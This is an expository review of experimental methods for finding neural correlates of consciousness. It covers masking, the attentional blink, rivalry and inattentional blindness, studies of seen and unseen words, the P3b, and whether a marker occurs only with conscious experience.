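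*The trouble with cognitive subtraction* recommends factorial designs, in which experimenters vary two things independently and check whether the effect of one depends on the other. For example, they might compare seen and unseen faces both when people are distracted and when they attend closely. If activity rises from 2 for unseen faces to 5 for seen faces under distraction, but from 4 to 10 under close attention, the effects of seeing and attending do not simply add up. A single subtraction would have given 3 or 6, depending on how attentive people were. The design is harder to use with consciousness than with most things because distracting people also makes them miss more faces.

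### Keeping a stimulus out of consciousness

Experimenters have several ways to stop people from noticing something their eyes take in. Only some of these techniques can keep the physical stimulus the same while the experience changes.

In masking, the experimenter flashes a target, such as a word, for a few hundredths of a second and shows another pattern, the mask, just before or after it. People would normally see the target by itself, but the mask can leave them unaware of it. Whether they see it depends partly on the interval between target and mask, so experimenters can change the interval to make the target visible on some trials and not on others. The target is the same on both kinds of trial, but the timing of the display differs.

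The attentional blink does not require a faint target. People watch a rapid series of items, looking for two targets, and those who notice the first often miss the second if it follows soon after. The same series can lead to a hit on one trial and a miss on the next, so experimenters can compare hits and misses with the stimulus held constant. The stimulus does differ if they instead compare second targets that follow the first closely with ones that come later. Navajas, Rey and Quian Quiroga (2014), in *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, warn that the effect varies enormously from person to person, making it hard to find one setting that works for everybody.

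In binocular rivalry, the stimulus stays constant for as long as the experimenter likes while the person's perception changes. One eye receives, say, a face and the other a house, and the person usually sees the face for a while, then the house, then the face again. Lepauvre and Melloni describe recordings from monkeys in which neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing, closely followed what the animals reported seeing. Activity in the primary visual cortex was more closely related to the images reaching the eyes.

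The experimenter cannot decide when these switches happen or how long each percept lasts. Rivalry also involves a comparison between two experiences, since the house appears when the face vanishes. If a neuron became less active at that moment, the cause might be the disappearance of the face or the appearance of the house.

Flash suppression lets the experimenter control the switch. The experimenter shows an image to one eye and then suddenly shows a different image to the other. The new image replaces the old one in the person's experience, even if the old one is still being shown. Because the display changes at that moment, comparing brain activity before and after the switch is not fair. But if a face comes first on some trials and a house on others, both kinds of trial can end with the same pair of images and differ only in the order in which the images appeared.

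A variant, continuous flash suppression, can hide an image for much longer. One eye receives a flickering series of patterns while the other receives the image. Some experimenters have compared these trials with trials that had no flicker. The displays therefore differed, and the flicker itself causes a lot of brain activity.

Near-threshold stimuli are pictures or sounds so weak that people notice them on about half of trials. They work without a mask or a competing image. If experimenters keep the strength fixed, the stimulus is the same whether or not people notice it.

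Inattentional blindness depends on people not expecting the stimulus. Stockart and colleagues describe a version with up to three phases. People first do a task in the centre of a screen, not knowing that other stimuli will appear toward the edge. The experimenter then tells them about these stimuli and repeats the task. In a third phase, the stimuli may become part of the task. The images can stay the same throughout while people's knowledge of them changes. The unaware phase has to come first, because people can't return to not knowing about the stimuli. Comparing the phases therefore mixes the effects of awareness with those of practice, tiredness and any attention people start paying to the edge of the screen.

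### When the stimulus changes too

In masking experiments, a difference in the display can be mistaken for a difference in consciousness. Suppose the mask comes 30 milliseconds after the face on unseen trials and 100 milliseconds after it on seen trials. The brain responds to the mask as well as the face, and its response to the mask starts 70 milliseconds later on seen trials. If the experimenter aligns the recordings by when the face appeared and subtracts one from the other, the two mask responses will not cancel. A difference will appear even if the brain responded identically to the seen and unseen faces. Stockart and colleagues point out that experimenters using backward masking, in which the mask follows the target, have systematically varied the mask's timing or duration between conditions, which they regard as a possible confound in the brain results.

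An experimenter could also record the response to the mask alone and subtract it, but this removes the problem only if the response to a face followed by a mask is the sum of the responses to each alone. A mask hides a face because the two interact, so that assumption is especially doubtful in masking.

Navajas and colleagues consider several ways to make the displays more alike. Experimenters can use a milder version of the same manipulation on seen trials, for instance by adding less visual noise to a picture or lowering the contrast of the flickering patterns. This is better than leaving the manipulation out, but differences in contrast or brightness can still change brain activity considerably. Experimenters can also match the pictures for brightness, contrast and fine detail, which rules out those features as explanations but not others they did not think to match.

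Navajas and colleagues' preferred solution is to use identical stimuli and sort the trials by what people report. In their own experiment, they showed people faces with varying amounts of random visual noise for 57 milliseconds, followed by a mask for 443 milliseconds. The computer added noise after each "seen" answer and removed some after each "unseen" answer. It ran two such sequences at once and switched between them at random. The noise settled at a level where people saw about half the faces, and the researchers compared seen and unseen faces with the same amount of noise.

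The average electrical response over the right side of the visual cortex had three peaks. Only one, a negative peak about 170 milliseconds after the face appeared, differed significantly between seen and unseen faces. Navajas and colleagues could also use the size of this peak on individual trials to decode whether the person had reported the face. Since the noise level and the mask were the same, neither can explain the difference. But if the computer generated a new noise pattern for each face, some patterns may have covered the eyes or mouth better than others, making those faces harder to see at the same noise level.

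Controlling the stimulus did not settle where or when the correlate occurs. In other experiments that Navajas and colleagues review, neurons in the medial temporal lobe fired about 300 milliseconds or more after a picture appeared, and only if the person recognised it. Their response was all-or-none even when the same picture was shown for the same length of time. These neurons are highly selective. One responded to seven different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and places.

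Navajas and colleagues suggest that the early and late signals reflect different conscious processes. They link the early signal, in the visual cortex at about 100 to 200 milliseconds, to "perceptual awareness", the recognition of a stimulus. They link the late signal, from the medial temporal neurons, to "contextual awareness", a richer grasp of the associations and memories tied to the stimulus. As evidence, they cite patients such as H.M., who lost the medial temporal region on both sides of the brain. These patients had severe memory problems but could still recognise faces they had learned before the damage.

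The patients are good evidence that people can recognise a face without these medial temporal neurons. It is less clear that the neurons support a second kind of awareness, because they might only be retrieving or storing memories after an ordinary experience of the face, which would produce the same recordings. Navajas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers interpret the activity as a consequence of conscious recognition.

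Using identical stimuli also limits what experimenters can study. If a picture is clear enough, people see it on every trial, which leaves no trials on which they missed it for comparison. The method therefore works best with experiences near the threshold of perception, and the brain activity that accompanies an uncertain glimpse may not be typical of ordinary vision.

People can see a faint face on one trial and miss an identical one on the next. Since the picture is the same, something in the person must have differed, such as their attention, their expectations or the state of their visual cortex. When experimenters sort trials by report, they also sort them by this difference. Bachmann (2015), in *On the brain-imaging markers of neural correlates of consciousness*, cites an EEG experiment with masked stimuli in which brain activity differed between seen and unseen trials before the stimulus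 appeared. That activity could not have been a response to the stimulus, but it may have affected whether people saw it.

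## Word recognition with and without consciousness

To read a word, the brain has to register the shapes, identify the letters in upper or lower case, recognise the word, and retrieve its sound and meaning. Experimenters can ask how many of these steps still happen when a person does not notice the word, and what else happens when the person does. Much of the best-known work comes from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his collaborators, who also developed global neuronal workspace theory and so were often testing their own predictions.

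### Words shown for 29 milliseconds

In *Cerebral mechanisms of word masking and unconscious repetition priming*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2001) showed people a rapid stream of blank screens and masks made of diamonds and squares. Now and then a four-letter French noun appeared for 29 milliseconds. Blank screens came just before and after the word in the visible condition, and masks replaced those blanks in the masked condition. Fifteen people watched the stream in an fMRI scanner and 12 others did so while wearing EEG electrodes. All silently named any word they saw.

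Masks cause brain activity of their own, so the experiment included control sequences with the same timing but no word. The researchers subtracted each control from the matching word condition to estimate the separate responses to visible and masked words. They could then see what the unseen words had activated and how that differed from the response to seen words. Like other mask subtractions, this relies on the doubtful assumption that the responses to the target and the mask simply add up.

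The masks hid the words almost completely. People detected 90.2 per cent of the visible words and could name most of those. They detected 0.7 per cent of the masked words, compared with a false alarm rate of 0.2 per cent, and named a masked word only once. When they had to choose which of two words had just been masked, they were right 52.9 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

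Visible words activated a network that included the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, along with parietal, prefrontal and motor-related areas. Masked words activated only two parts of this network. One ran along the left visual cortex into the fusiform gyrus, as far as an area that responds to written words wherever they appear in view, and the other was in the left precentral cortex, toward the back of the frontal lobe. These responses were much weaker than those to visible words and shrank further along the network, from 19 per cent as large in the visual cortex to 8.6 per cent in the fusiform gyrus and 5.2 per cent in the precentral cortex.

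Dehaene and colleagues found no prefrontal or parietal response to masked words, even with a fairly lenient statistical threshold. But if the response shrank at each stage of processing, the scanner could easily have missed what was left of it.

The EEG results were similar. An early positive peak over the visual cortex was about 23 per cent as large for masked words as for visible ones, and a negative peak at about 250 milliseconds was about 8 per cent as large. Visible words then produced a broad positive wave that peaked at 476 milliseconds, which the researchers called the P3 and others call the P3b. They did not find a P3 for masked words, although these did produce a small positive response near the top of the head in the same period (0.33 microvolts, compared with 2.04 for visible words).

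When words were visible, activity in the fusiform gyrus also became more closely correlated with activity in parts of the frontal lobe. This could mean that conscious perception involves communication between distant areas. But people silently named only the words they saw, and Dehaene and colleagues acknowledged that some of the extra activity probably came from the naming. They left later research to determine which differences helped make the words visible and which resulted from seeing them.

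### The same word in capitals

A faint response in the fusiform gyrus might have been general activity that any unseen shape would cause. To test this, Dehaene and colleagues used priming, in which one stimulus affects the response to a later one. They showed ten people a masked word for 29 milliseconds and then a visible word for half a second. Participants pressed a button to say whether the visible word named something natural or man-made. The two words could be the same or different, and in the same case or not, so "RADIO" might follow "radio".

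People answered faster when the hidden word was the same as the visible one, even if only one of them was in capitals. The left fusiform gyrus also responded less to repeated words, and changing the case made no significant difference. Two areas in the right visual cortex showed this reduction only when the case stayed the same. This suggests that the areas on the right registered the shapes on the screen, while the left fusiform gyrus registered something more abstract, such as which letters were present.

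Dehaene and colleagues could not tell whether the fusiform effect came from letters, sounds or meanings, so it is unclear how much further the brain processed the hidden words. Also, whenever the two words differed, one named something natural and the other something man-made, so the hidden word always favoured the wrong button. Some of the difference in speed could have come from this conflict rather than from recognising a repeated word.

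The hidden words may also have been partly detectable. In a forced choice, people identified them 53.6 per cent of the time. The paper reports this as non-significant (p > 0.10), but its test statistic (t = 2.10 with nine degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.065. With only ten participants, this is weak evidence either way on whether people could identify the words slightly better than chance.

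A later experiment supports the main finding. *Neural repetition suppression in ventral occipito temporal cortex* reports that areas selective for written words initially responded less to repeated words whether or not people were conscious of them. Conscious perception affected the size of this reduction only after about 300 milliseconds.

### Ignition

Workspace theorists explain the difference between seen and unseen words by "ignition", a sudden spread of activity across the brain that then sustains itself. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, give three conditions that a visual stimulus has to meet to become conscious:

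1. Neurons in the visual cortex represent the specific features that the person will see.
2. Their activity is strong enough, and lasts long enough, to reach a second network that includes parietal and prefrontal areas.
3. Signals going forward from the visual areas and signals coming back to them amplify each other, until the whole network keeps itself active.

On this account, a masked word meets only the first condition. Its activity passes forward through the brain and fades.

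A toy example shows why the result should be all-or-none. Suppose that activity in the network halves on each cycle if it is below 10 units, and doubles if it is above 10, up to a maximum of 100. A stimulus that starts the network at 9 will leave it at 4.5, then 2.25, and soon almost nothing. One that starts it at 11 will take it to 22, 44, 88 and then 100. The feedback turns a small difference between the two stimuli into a large difference in activity.

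The theory therefore predicts that the activity caused by seen and unseen words will be similar at first and then diverge sharply, with the later activity reaching the prefrontal cortex. According to recurrent processing theory, the important difference could come earlier and stay at the back of the brain.

### Recordings inside the brain

Gaillard and colleagues tested the workspace predictions in ten epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. A word appeared for 29 milliseconds after a row of hash signs. On masked trials a row of ampersands followed it, and on visible trials nothing did. As in the scanner experiment, the researchers subtracted the activity recorded on trials with the same masks but no word. On every trial, the patients judged whether the word was threatening, such as "danger", or neutral, such as "cousin". Their sensitivity (d′) was 2.24 for visible words and 0.02 for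 masked ones.

Masked words changed the voltage at 43 of the 176 recording sites, and visible words changed it at 121. In the frontal lobe, 6 of 19 sites responded to masked words and 18 to visible ones. Unseen words can therefore affect the frontal lobe, including parts of the prefrontal cortex where the scanner had detected no response. But the 19 frontal sites came from only two patients, and none was in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part that is prominent in many accounts of the workspace.

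The first responses to masked and visible words were often indistinguishable. On average they began to differ at 215 milliseconds in the occipital lobe, 275 in the temporal lobe and 347 in the frontal lobe. Four measures then separated the conditions:

- **Sustained voltage changes.** The response to a visible word lasted 378 milliseconds on average, compared with 60 for a masked word.
- **Changes in power.** Both kinds of word increased fast "high-gamma" activity, at 50 to 100 cycles per second, during the first 200 milliseconds. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds only visible words did so, and they also reduced slower alpha and beta activity.
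- **Long-distance synchrony.** Between 300 and 500 milliseconds, visible words made beta oscillations, at 13 to 30 cycles per second, keep a more consistent timing relative to each other at different sites. This included sites in opposite hemispheres.
- **Granger causality.** In the same period, activity at one site became more useful for predicting what would happen next at another.

The last measure is less familiar and its name is misleading. Let x(t) be the voltage at one site at time t, and y(t) the voltage at another. The researchers first predicted x from its own past:

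x(t) = a₁x(t−1) + … + a₈x(t−8) + error

They then added the past of the other site:

x(t) = a₁x(t−1) + … + a₈x(t−8) + b₁y(t−1) + … + b₈y(t−8) + error

The eight samples covered 20 milliseconds. If the second equation predicts x better than the first, y is said to "Granger-cause" x. But a third area that sends signals to both sites, and reaches y first, could produce the same result even if y does not influence x.

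The statistical evidence for synchrony and Granger causality is also weaker than it looks. The tests treated more than a thousand pairs of sites as independent observations, although many pairs shared a site and all came from ten people.

The results broadly fit the workspace predictions, but not in every detail. Simulations of the theory had suggested that distant areas would synchronise at gamma frequencies, but they synchronised at beta frequencies instead. Gaillard and colleagues think that gamma cycles may be too short for signals to stay in step over long distances, which is plausible and is supported by other recordings. A quarter of the voltage changes caused by masked words also occurred unexpectedly late, at around 600 to 700 milliseconds, so a late response is not enough to show that someone saw a word.

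Gaillard and colleagues concluded that no single measure characterises conscious access. Masked words also produced voltage changes, even in the frontal lobe, as well as gamma activity and some brief beta synchrony within the visual cortex. The combination of late, sustained changes distinguished visible words from masked ones. They suggested giving up on "a putative unique marker" and thinking instead of a pattern of activity across the brain that many overlapping measures can detect.

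The four measures could all reflect one underlying event, as Gaillard and colleagues suspected, rather than four separate neural correlates. Or some may reflect the experience and others the decision about whether the word was threatening. The patients made that decision on masked trials too, but only by guessing. The masks also made the words harder to process from the start, so some of the difference may come from weak visual signals.

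### The threshold for seeing a digit

Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, made digits visible in small steps to study what happens near the boundary between visible and invisible. A comparison between words that are almost always visible and words that are almost never visible cannot show this. Twelve people saw a digit for 16 milliseconds, followed by a mask of letters around the same spot. The mask began 16, 33, 50, 66, 83 or 100 milliseconds after the digit. People then said whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5 and rated its visibility on a 21-position scale.

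The ratings fell mostly into two groups, one at "not seen" and the other near maximum visibility. As the delay increased, the proportion of seen digits followed an S-shaped curve that rose steeply between 33 and 66 milliseconds and had its midpoint at about 44 milliseconds. Accuracy followed a similar curve, with a midpoint of about 41 milliseconds, although people were better than chance on some digits they rated as unseen.

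Del Cul and colleagues looked for event-related potentials that behaved the same way. After subtracting the response to the mask alone, they found that two early responses barely changed with the delay. Others grew, but fastest at short delays rather than around the threshold. Only the P3 followed the S-shaped curve. They also compared seen with unseen digits at a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds, using the nine people who had enough trials of both. Again, only the P3 differed, from about 270 milliseconds onward.

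Their estimates of the activity's sources pointed to a wide network across the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, as ignition would predict. Such estimates from scalp recordings are uncertain, but the two timing comparisons do not depend on them. Testing only the two extremes, the shortest and longest delays, would have been misleading. Several earlier responses were also larger for the longest delay, so they would have looked like correlates of seeing.

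Del Cul and colleagues concluded that the late stage "can be regarded as a marker of consciousness". This was a strong early case for the P3b as such a marker, because the finding held both when visibility changed with the stimulus and when it varied while the stimulus stayed the same.

The S-shaped curve can identify activity that goes with seeing, but it cannot separate the basis of an experience from its effects. Suppose a seen digit produces a response of 4 microvolts and an unseen one a response of 1. If people see 10 per cent of digits at one delay, 50 per cent at another and 90 per cent at a third, the average responses will be 1.3, 2.5 and 3.7 microvolts, which increase linearly with the proportion of digits seen. Any process that occurs whenever people see a digit, including storing it in memory or getting ready to rate it, would produce the same pattern.

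Unseen digits also produced a small P3-like response compared with trials without a digit. Del Cul and colleagues took this as evidence that weak, brief activity can reach the same network without igniting it. On their view, only a P3 above a certain size counts as the marker. They also noted that some of their statistical results were weak and that a more sensitive method might find earlier differences.

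### Words missed during the attentional blink

Masking weakens the visual signal, but the attentional blink can make people miss a word that is readable. In *Timing of the brain events underlying access to consciousness during the attentional blink*, Sergent, Baillet and Dehaene (2005) showed people a rapid series of letter strings containing two targets. The first was a string such as "OXXO" and the second was a number word such as "cinq", French for "five". The second target followed the first by either 258 or 688 milliseconds, and people rated its visibility on a scale from unseen to fully seen.

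At the shorter interval, people missed many of the words. The earliest visual responses were the same for seen and missed words. According to Del Cul and colleagues, the responses began to diverge between 170 and 300 milliseconds, with a critical transition at about 270. Activity then spread through a frontal, parietal and temporal network for seen words but not for missed ones. The ratings again fell into two groups. In a March lecture, Dehaene (2026) still presented the result as evidence that conscious perception is all-or-nothing.

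This is better evidence for a late difference than the masking experiments provide, because a weaker stimulus cannot explain it. *Disruption of visual awareness during the attentional blink* (Harris, McMahon and Woldorff, 2013) likewise attributes the loss of awareness to a selective disruption of late processing. However, responses to seen and missed words had already diverged at an intermediate stage, so the difference did not begin with the late network. The earlier difference might be a step toward ignition, as Dehaene's group thinks, or it might already be part of the experience.

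### Do unseen words have meaning?

If a missed word gets through the early visual stages intact, the brain may also work out what it means. *Word meanings can be accessed but not reported during the attentional blink* (Luck, Vogel and Shapiro, 1996) tested this with the N400, a negative brain response at about 400 milliseconds. The N400 is larger for a word that does not fit what came before, so after "doctor" it would be larger for "table" than for "nurse". The brain can produce this difference only if it has processed the words' meanings.

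Luck and colleagues found a meaning-related response to words that people could not report. They concluded that people still process a word during the attentional blink, but that the blink causes them to lose it afterwards, perhaps because it never gets into short-term memory.

The experiment shows that the brain can process the meaning of a word that a person cannot later report, but it does not show that this processing was unconscious. People gave their answers one or two seconds after the word appeared, so they may have briefly experienced the word and then forgotten it. Luck and colleagues' own explanation, that information is lost after perception, is compatible with this possibility.

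Missed words do not always produce an N400. *Electrophysiological Evidence for Both Perceptual and Postperceptual Selection during the Attentional Blink* (2007) describes experiments that varied how hard it was to perceive the first target. During the blink, the second word still produced an N400 when the first target was easy to perceive, but produced none when it was hard. So the brain does not process the meaning of every missed word, and how far it processes one seems to depend on how much attention remains after the first target.

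Guida, Kim and colleagues (2024) used photographs of natural scenes in three studies and found that the attentional blink suppressed the N400 (*The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes*). This result counts against the broader claim that the blink leaves the processing of meaning untouched, though people may process words more automatically than scenes after years of reading.

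Other methods have also given mixed results. Gaillard and colleagues cite earlier recordings from their group in which the emotional meaning of masked words affected the amygdala. Their own main comparison, between words and blank screens, could not test this, because a brain area could distinguish the two without registering what any word meant. Eo, Cha and colleagues (2016) list several studies that found no sign of semantic processing when one eye's image suppressed a word shown to the other eye. They suggest that attention may explain the disagreement, since paying less attention weakens this kind of suppression.

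There is fairly good evidence that unseen words activate representations of letters. Whether the brain also processes the words' meaning seems to depend on the method, and the most convincing positive result comes from words that people may have seen and forgotten.

### Words in the background

In masking and attentional blink experiments, people are usually looking for the words. Schelonka, Graulty and colleagues (2017), in *ERP signatures of conscious and unconscious word and letter perception*, hid them in plain view. While people did an unrelated task, line segments in the background sometimes formed words or strings of consonants. They used all three phases of the inattentional blindness design:

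| Phase | Task | Awareness of the words and letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrelated task | Nearly half of the participants did not notice them |
| 2 | Same unrelated task | Everyone noticed them |
| 3 | Task about the words and letters | Everyone noticed them |

Words and letter strings produced a distinct response at about 200 to 280 milliseconds in every phase, even in people who had not noticed them. Schelonka and colleagues took this as a sign that the brain was processing the letters. They found no evidence that the brain also distinguished real words from consonant strings, so unconscious reading in this experiment seems to have stopped before word recognition.

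A later negative response, at about 320 to 380 milliseconds, appeared only when people were aware of the words and letters, whatever their task. It resembled the visual awareness negativity, though it came later than usual. The P3b appeared only in the third phase, when the words and letters were relevant to the task.

In the second phase, people noticed the words but did not produce a P3b, which is a problem for treating the P3b as a marker of consciousness. Dehaene's experiments could not have revealed this, because participants always had to name, classify or rate what they saw. The problem extends beyond words, as Cohen and colleagues (2024) note that the P3b disappears in no-report paradigms.

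The experiment's weakest part is how it identified people who were unaware in the first phase. According to Nartker and colleagues (2025), research on inattentional blindness relies on asking people whether they noticed anything unusual, which is a poor measure. Someone with a vague impression might say no. If some of the supposedly unaware people had seen the letters faintly, the early response would be weaker evidence of unconscious processing. This would not affect the missing P3b in the second phase, when everyone had noticed the words.

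### Shared activity and activity found only with report

| Experiment | Activity for both seen and unseen stimuli | Activity found only, or far more strongly, for seen stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| Dehaene and colleagues, masked words | Left visual, fusiform and precentral cortex, much weaker when unseen | Prefrontal and parietal activity; P3 |
| Gaillard and colleagues, masked words | Brief voltage changes in all lobes; early gamma activity | Sustained voltage and gamma changes; long-distance synchrony and Granger causality |
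| Del Cul and colleagues, masked digits | Early visual responses; a small P3-like response | A large P3 |
| Sergent and colleagues, blinked words | Earliest visual responses | Spread to a frontal, parietal and temporal network |
| Schelonka and colleagues, unnoticed words and letters | Response to letters at 200 to 280 milliseconds | Negativity at 320 to 380 milliseconds; P3b only if relevant to the task |

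The activity shared by masked and visible words is mostly early and in the visual areas, though some occurs elsewhere, and its strength varies greatly. In the scanner experiment, the fusiform gyrus responded less than a tenth as strongly to masked words as to visible ones. Whether this weak response rules the region out as a correlate of consciousness depends on whether the region's stronger, longer-lasting activity ever occurs without conscious experience of the word.

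In most of these experiments, the activity that appeared only when people saw a stimulus also appeared only when they could report it. Schelonka and colleagues separated seeing from reporting by letting people notice words without giving them a task to perform on those words. The earlier negativity remained, but the P3b disappeared.

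## Whether a marker occurs only with consciousness

Researchers often say that a good marker of consciousness should be unique, but they use the word in different ways. It can mean that the marker never occurs without consciousness, that consciousness never occurs without the marker, or that no other event would serve as well as a marker.

A marker can have one of these properties without the others. In the toy case, a person sees red whenever regions A and B are both active or region D is active. Activity in D is exclusive to seeing red but not universal, because the person sometimes sees red through A and B. Nor is it the only exclusive marker, because joint activity in A and B is also exclusive. Activity in the brainstem's arousal system is universal but not exclusive, because it is present whenever a healthy person sees a word and is just as strong when the person misses one.

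Gaillard and colleagues advised against looking for a unique marker of consciousness, by which they mostly meant a single one, because they thought several overlapping measures could detect the same pattern of activity. In this field, "unique" ordinarily means that a marker occurs only with consciousness, and arguments about whether something can be a neural correlate of consciousness usually concern that sense.

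"Without consciousness" here means without consciousness of the particular stimulus. Someone who misses a masked word is still awake, and probably sees the mask.

### Why uniqueness cannot identify the correlate

Neural activity N is sufficient for an experience E under conditions C if N never occurs under C without E. Experimenters can't check every possible case, but they can look for one under C in which N occurs without E. They can therefore test the part of sufficiency called uniqueness, which is the claim that N occurs only with E.

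Passing the test doesn't show that the activity underlies the experience. Koplik spots, small white specks inside the cheek, occur almost only in people with measles. A doctor who sees them can diagnose measles with confidence, but the spots are an effect of the infection.

A brain process could occur only with consciousness without producing it, just as Koplik spots occur only with measles but don't cause it. Suppose the brain stores a certain kind of memory only for words that a person has consciously seen. This storage would be a perfect marker of the experience, because it would never occur without it, even if blocking the storage left the experience unchanged. Requiring the correlate to be minimal wouldn't necessarily exclude the storage process, which might have no smaller part that also occurs only with the experience. A process that comes before the experience would also qualify as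 a marker if it always went on to produce the experience.

The NCC itself has to pass this test, so researchers can reject a candidate that fails, but one that passes may still be a cause or an effect rather than the NCC itself.

### How much a marker says about a single trial

Few real markers are strictly exclusive. Imagine one that appears on 90 per cent of the trials on which people see a stimulus and on 10 per cent of the trials on which they do not. How likely is it that someone saw the stimulus on a trial with the marker? The answer depends on how often people see the stimulus in the first place:

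P(seen | marker) = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

Here p is the proportion of trials on which people see the stimulus. The table gives the result for 1,000 trials.

| Proportion seen | Seen trials with the marker | Unseen trials with the marker | Probability of "seen", given the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90 per cent |
| A tenth | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50 per cent |

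The marker is the same in both rows, but it is much less informative in the second because unseen trials are so common that even a low false-alarm rate produces as many markers as the seen trials do.

If the marker never occurred on unseen trials, a trial with the marker would have a 100 per cent probability of being seen, whatever the value of p. But experimenters can't establish from a limited number of trials that the marker never occurs without consciousness. If they check 300 unseen trials and find no marker, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, since a marker that common would be absent from all 300 about one time in twenty. At that rate, and with a tenth of trials seen, a trial with the marker would have a 91 per cent probability of being seen.

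An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake and reject a marker that occurs only with consciousness. Suppose such a marker occurs on 90 per cent of seen trials, but people saw the stimulus on a tenth of the trials they called unseen. The marker will then occur on 9 per cent of the "unseen" trials, so it will seem to occur without consciousness.

### Rejecting a candidate

*Toward a computational theory of conscious processing* (Dehaene, Charles and colleagues, 2014) applies this reasoning to the whole brain. If a process can run without consciousness, it cannot be what sets conscious processing apart. Dehaene and colleagues concluded that most of the brain's computations can run unconsciously, and that conscious perception is characterised by the amplification of signals and their spread and integration across the brain.

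To reject a candidate in this way, an experimenter has to show that the person was not conscious of the stimulus, that their brain was in a normal condition, and that the activity was the same event as the proposed marker. Defenders of the candidate can dispute any of these claims.

The P3b is a good test of the rule because workspace theorists proposed it as a marker. A P3b on a trial where the person did not see the stimulus counts against the marker only if the P3b depends on that stimulus. The person may be conscious of the mask, or may be deciding that there was nothing to see, and either might produce a P3b.

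In *P3b, consciousness, and complex unconscious processing*, Silverstein, Snodgrass and colleagues (2015) used an oddball design, in which one stimulus is common and another is rare, and the rare one normally produces a larger P3b. They found a P3b, and even later slow activity, under conditions they described as rigorously subliminal, and concluded that the P3b is not a neural correlate of consciousness. A response to rarity can't come from a general decision that nothing was there, because people would make that decision after both common and rare stimuli.

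The result counts against the simplest claim, that a P3b occurs only with consciousness. It counts less against the version Del Cul and colleagues defended, in which a weak P3 can occur unconsciously and only a P3 above a certain size is a marker of consciousness. That version is testable only if researchers set the threshold before they see the results. Otherwise they could dismiss any P3 to an unseen stimulus as too small.

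Averaging makes it hard to apply such a threshold. In the 2001 experiment with masked words, the average response near the top of the head was about a sixth as large for masked words as for visible ones. The masked average could come from a small response on every trial, which would be consistent with a size threshold, or from a full-sized response on about one trial in six and none on the others, which would not. The few masked words that people did see would account for only about 4 per cent of this average. It is also unclear whether the average response to masked words was a P3.

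### Unseen stimuli and the prefrontal cortex

If the proposed marker is any activity in the prefrontal cortex, it fails the uniqueness test more clearly. In *Unconscious activation of the prefrontal no-go network* (2010), van Gaal and colleagues had people respond quickly unless a "no-go" signal told them to hold back. Some of these signals were masked so strongly that people were unaware of them, but they still activated the inferior frontal cortex and the pre-supplementary motor area, two frontal areas involved in stopping a movement. People also responded more slowly when this happened, as if they had started to hold back. Gaillard and colleagues likewise found that masked words could affect the frontal lobe.

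The review *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* lists other complex functions that may not need consciousness, including attention, monitoring conflicts between responses, and arithmetic. The evidence for some of them is disputed, and the review cites a dissenting study on the processing of meaning. But if even one of the better-supported cases is right, a general rule such as "prefrontal activity means consciousness" is false.

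Workspace theorists link consciousness to activity that ignites and sustains itself, not to all activity in the network, so a brief response to a masked signal in one part of the network is compatible with their claim. Conscious and unconscious activity in the same region might differ in strength, in duration, or in how the neurons represent the stimulus.

Some evidence supports using the strength of neural activity as a marker. Stockart and colleagues describe an experiment in which people said immediately whether they had detected a degraded, near-threshold face. Electrodes over face-selective parts of the visual cortex recorded stronger high-gamma activity when people reported seeing it, especially at sites further forward. The size and timing of this activity also correlated with the accuracy and speed of people's answers. If unseen faces weakly activate the same sites, activity there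 isn't unique to consciousness, though activity above a certain level might be.

Duration is a less promising marker than it once looked. Visible words produced much longer voltage changes than masked ones in Gaillard and colleagues' recordings. But Lab Manager's *Scientists Shed New Light on How the Brain Processes & Maintains* describes a later study in which researchers used machine learning to decode images from brain recordings. Contrary to their theoretical predictions, they found that high-level regions can partly maintain an image that people do not see. Lasting activity therefore does not occur only with consciousness either, although lasting activity that is also strong or widespread still could.

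Each of these replies replaces the original candidate with a narrower one. This is a reasonable way to make progress if researchers then also look for the narrower activity on unseen trials. To find out whether the representation is what differs, they have to record from neurons that respond to both seen and unseen stimuli.

### Neurons that follow the percept

Binocular rivalry is well suited to testing whether a marker occurs only with consciousness, because both images stay in front of the eyes while the viewer sees one and not the other. In 1997, David Sheinberg and Nikos Logothetis published recordings from monkeys trained to report which image they saw. About 90 per cent of the neurons they recorded in the inferotemporal cortex changed their activity with the reported percept. A related study had found such changes in only about 20 per cent of cells in the primary visual cortex.

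When an animal's percept switched between two images, the activity of its inferotemporal neurons changed, but less than when the experimenters physically replaced one image with the other. Many people concluded from such experiments that these neurons respond only to what an animal consciously sees, which would make their activity an excellent candidate for an exclusive marker. Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, point out that this is an exaggeration that had made its way into Wikipedia.

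Average firing rates could not distinguish between two possible explanations. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second when a face is shown alone and 10 times when an object is. During rivalry, it averages 40 when the monkey reports the face and 20 when the monkey reports the object. The neuron's firing might depend only on the image the monkey sees, with the monkey giving the wrong report on a quarter of trials, since three quarters of 50 plus a quarter of 10 is 40. Or the monkey might always report correctly, and the neuron might fire about 40 times a second on every trial where the monkey reports the face, because the unseen object also affects it.

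Hesse and Tsao recorded from two face patches, small areas of the inferotemporal cortex in which most cells prefer faces. One patch, ML, is at a middle stage of processing, and the other, AM, is at a later stage and receives signals from ML. They also used eye movements to infer what the monkeys perceived, instead of training them to report it. Each eye's image contained a small spot that kept jumping to new positions, and the monkeys had learned to follow a spot with their eyes. Because they generally saw only the spot in the dominant image, the spot they followed showed which image they perceived. In six people who did the same task and also pressed buttons to report what they saw, the two measures agreed on an average of 93 per cent of trials.

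Of the cells that distinguished the face from the object when each was shown alone, 57 per cent in ML and 73 per cent in AM followed the percept during rivalry and kept the same preference. When the researchers swapped the images' colours and the eyes that received them, most cells continued to follow the image, so they weren't just responding to one eye or one colour. The journal's reviewers thought this part of Hesse and Tsao confirmed what Sheinberg and Logothetis had reported.

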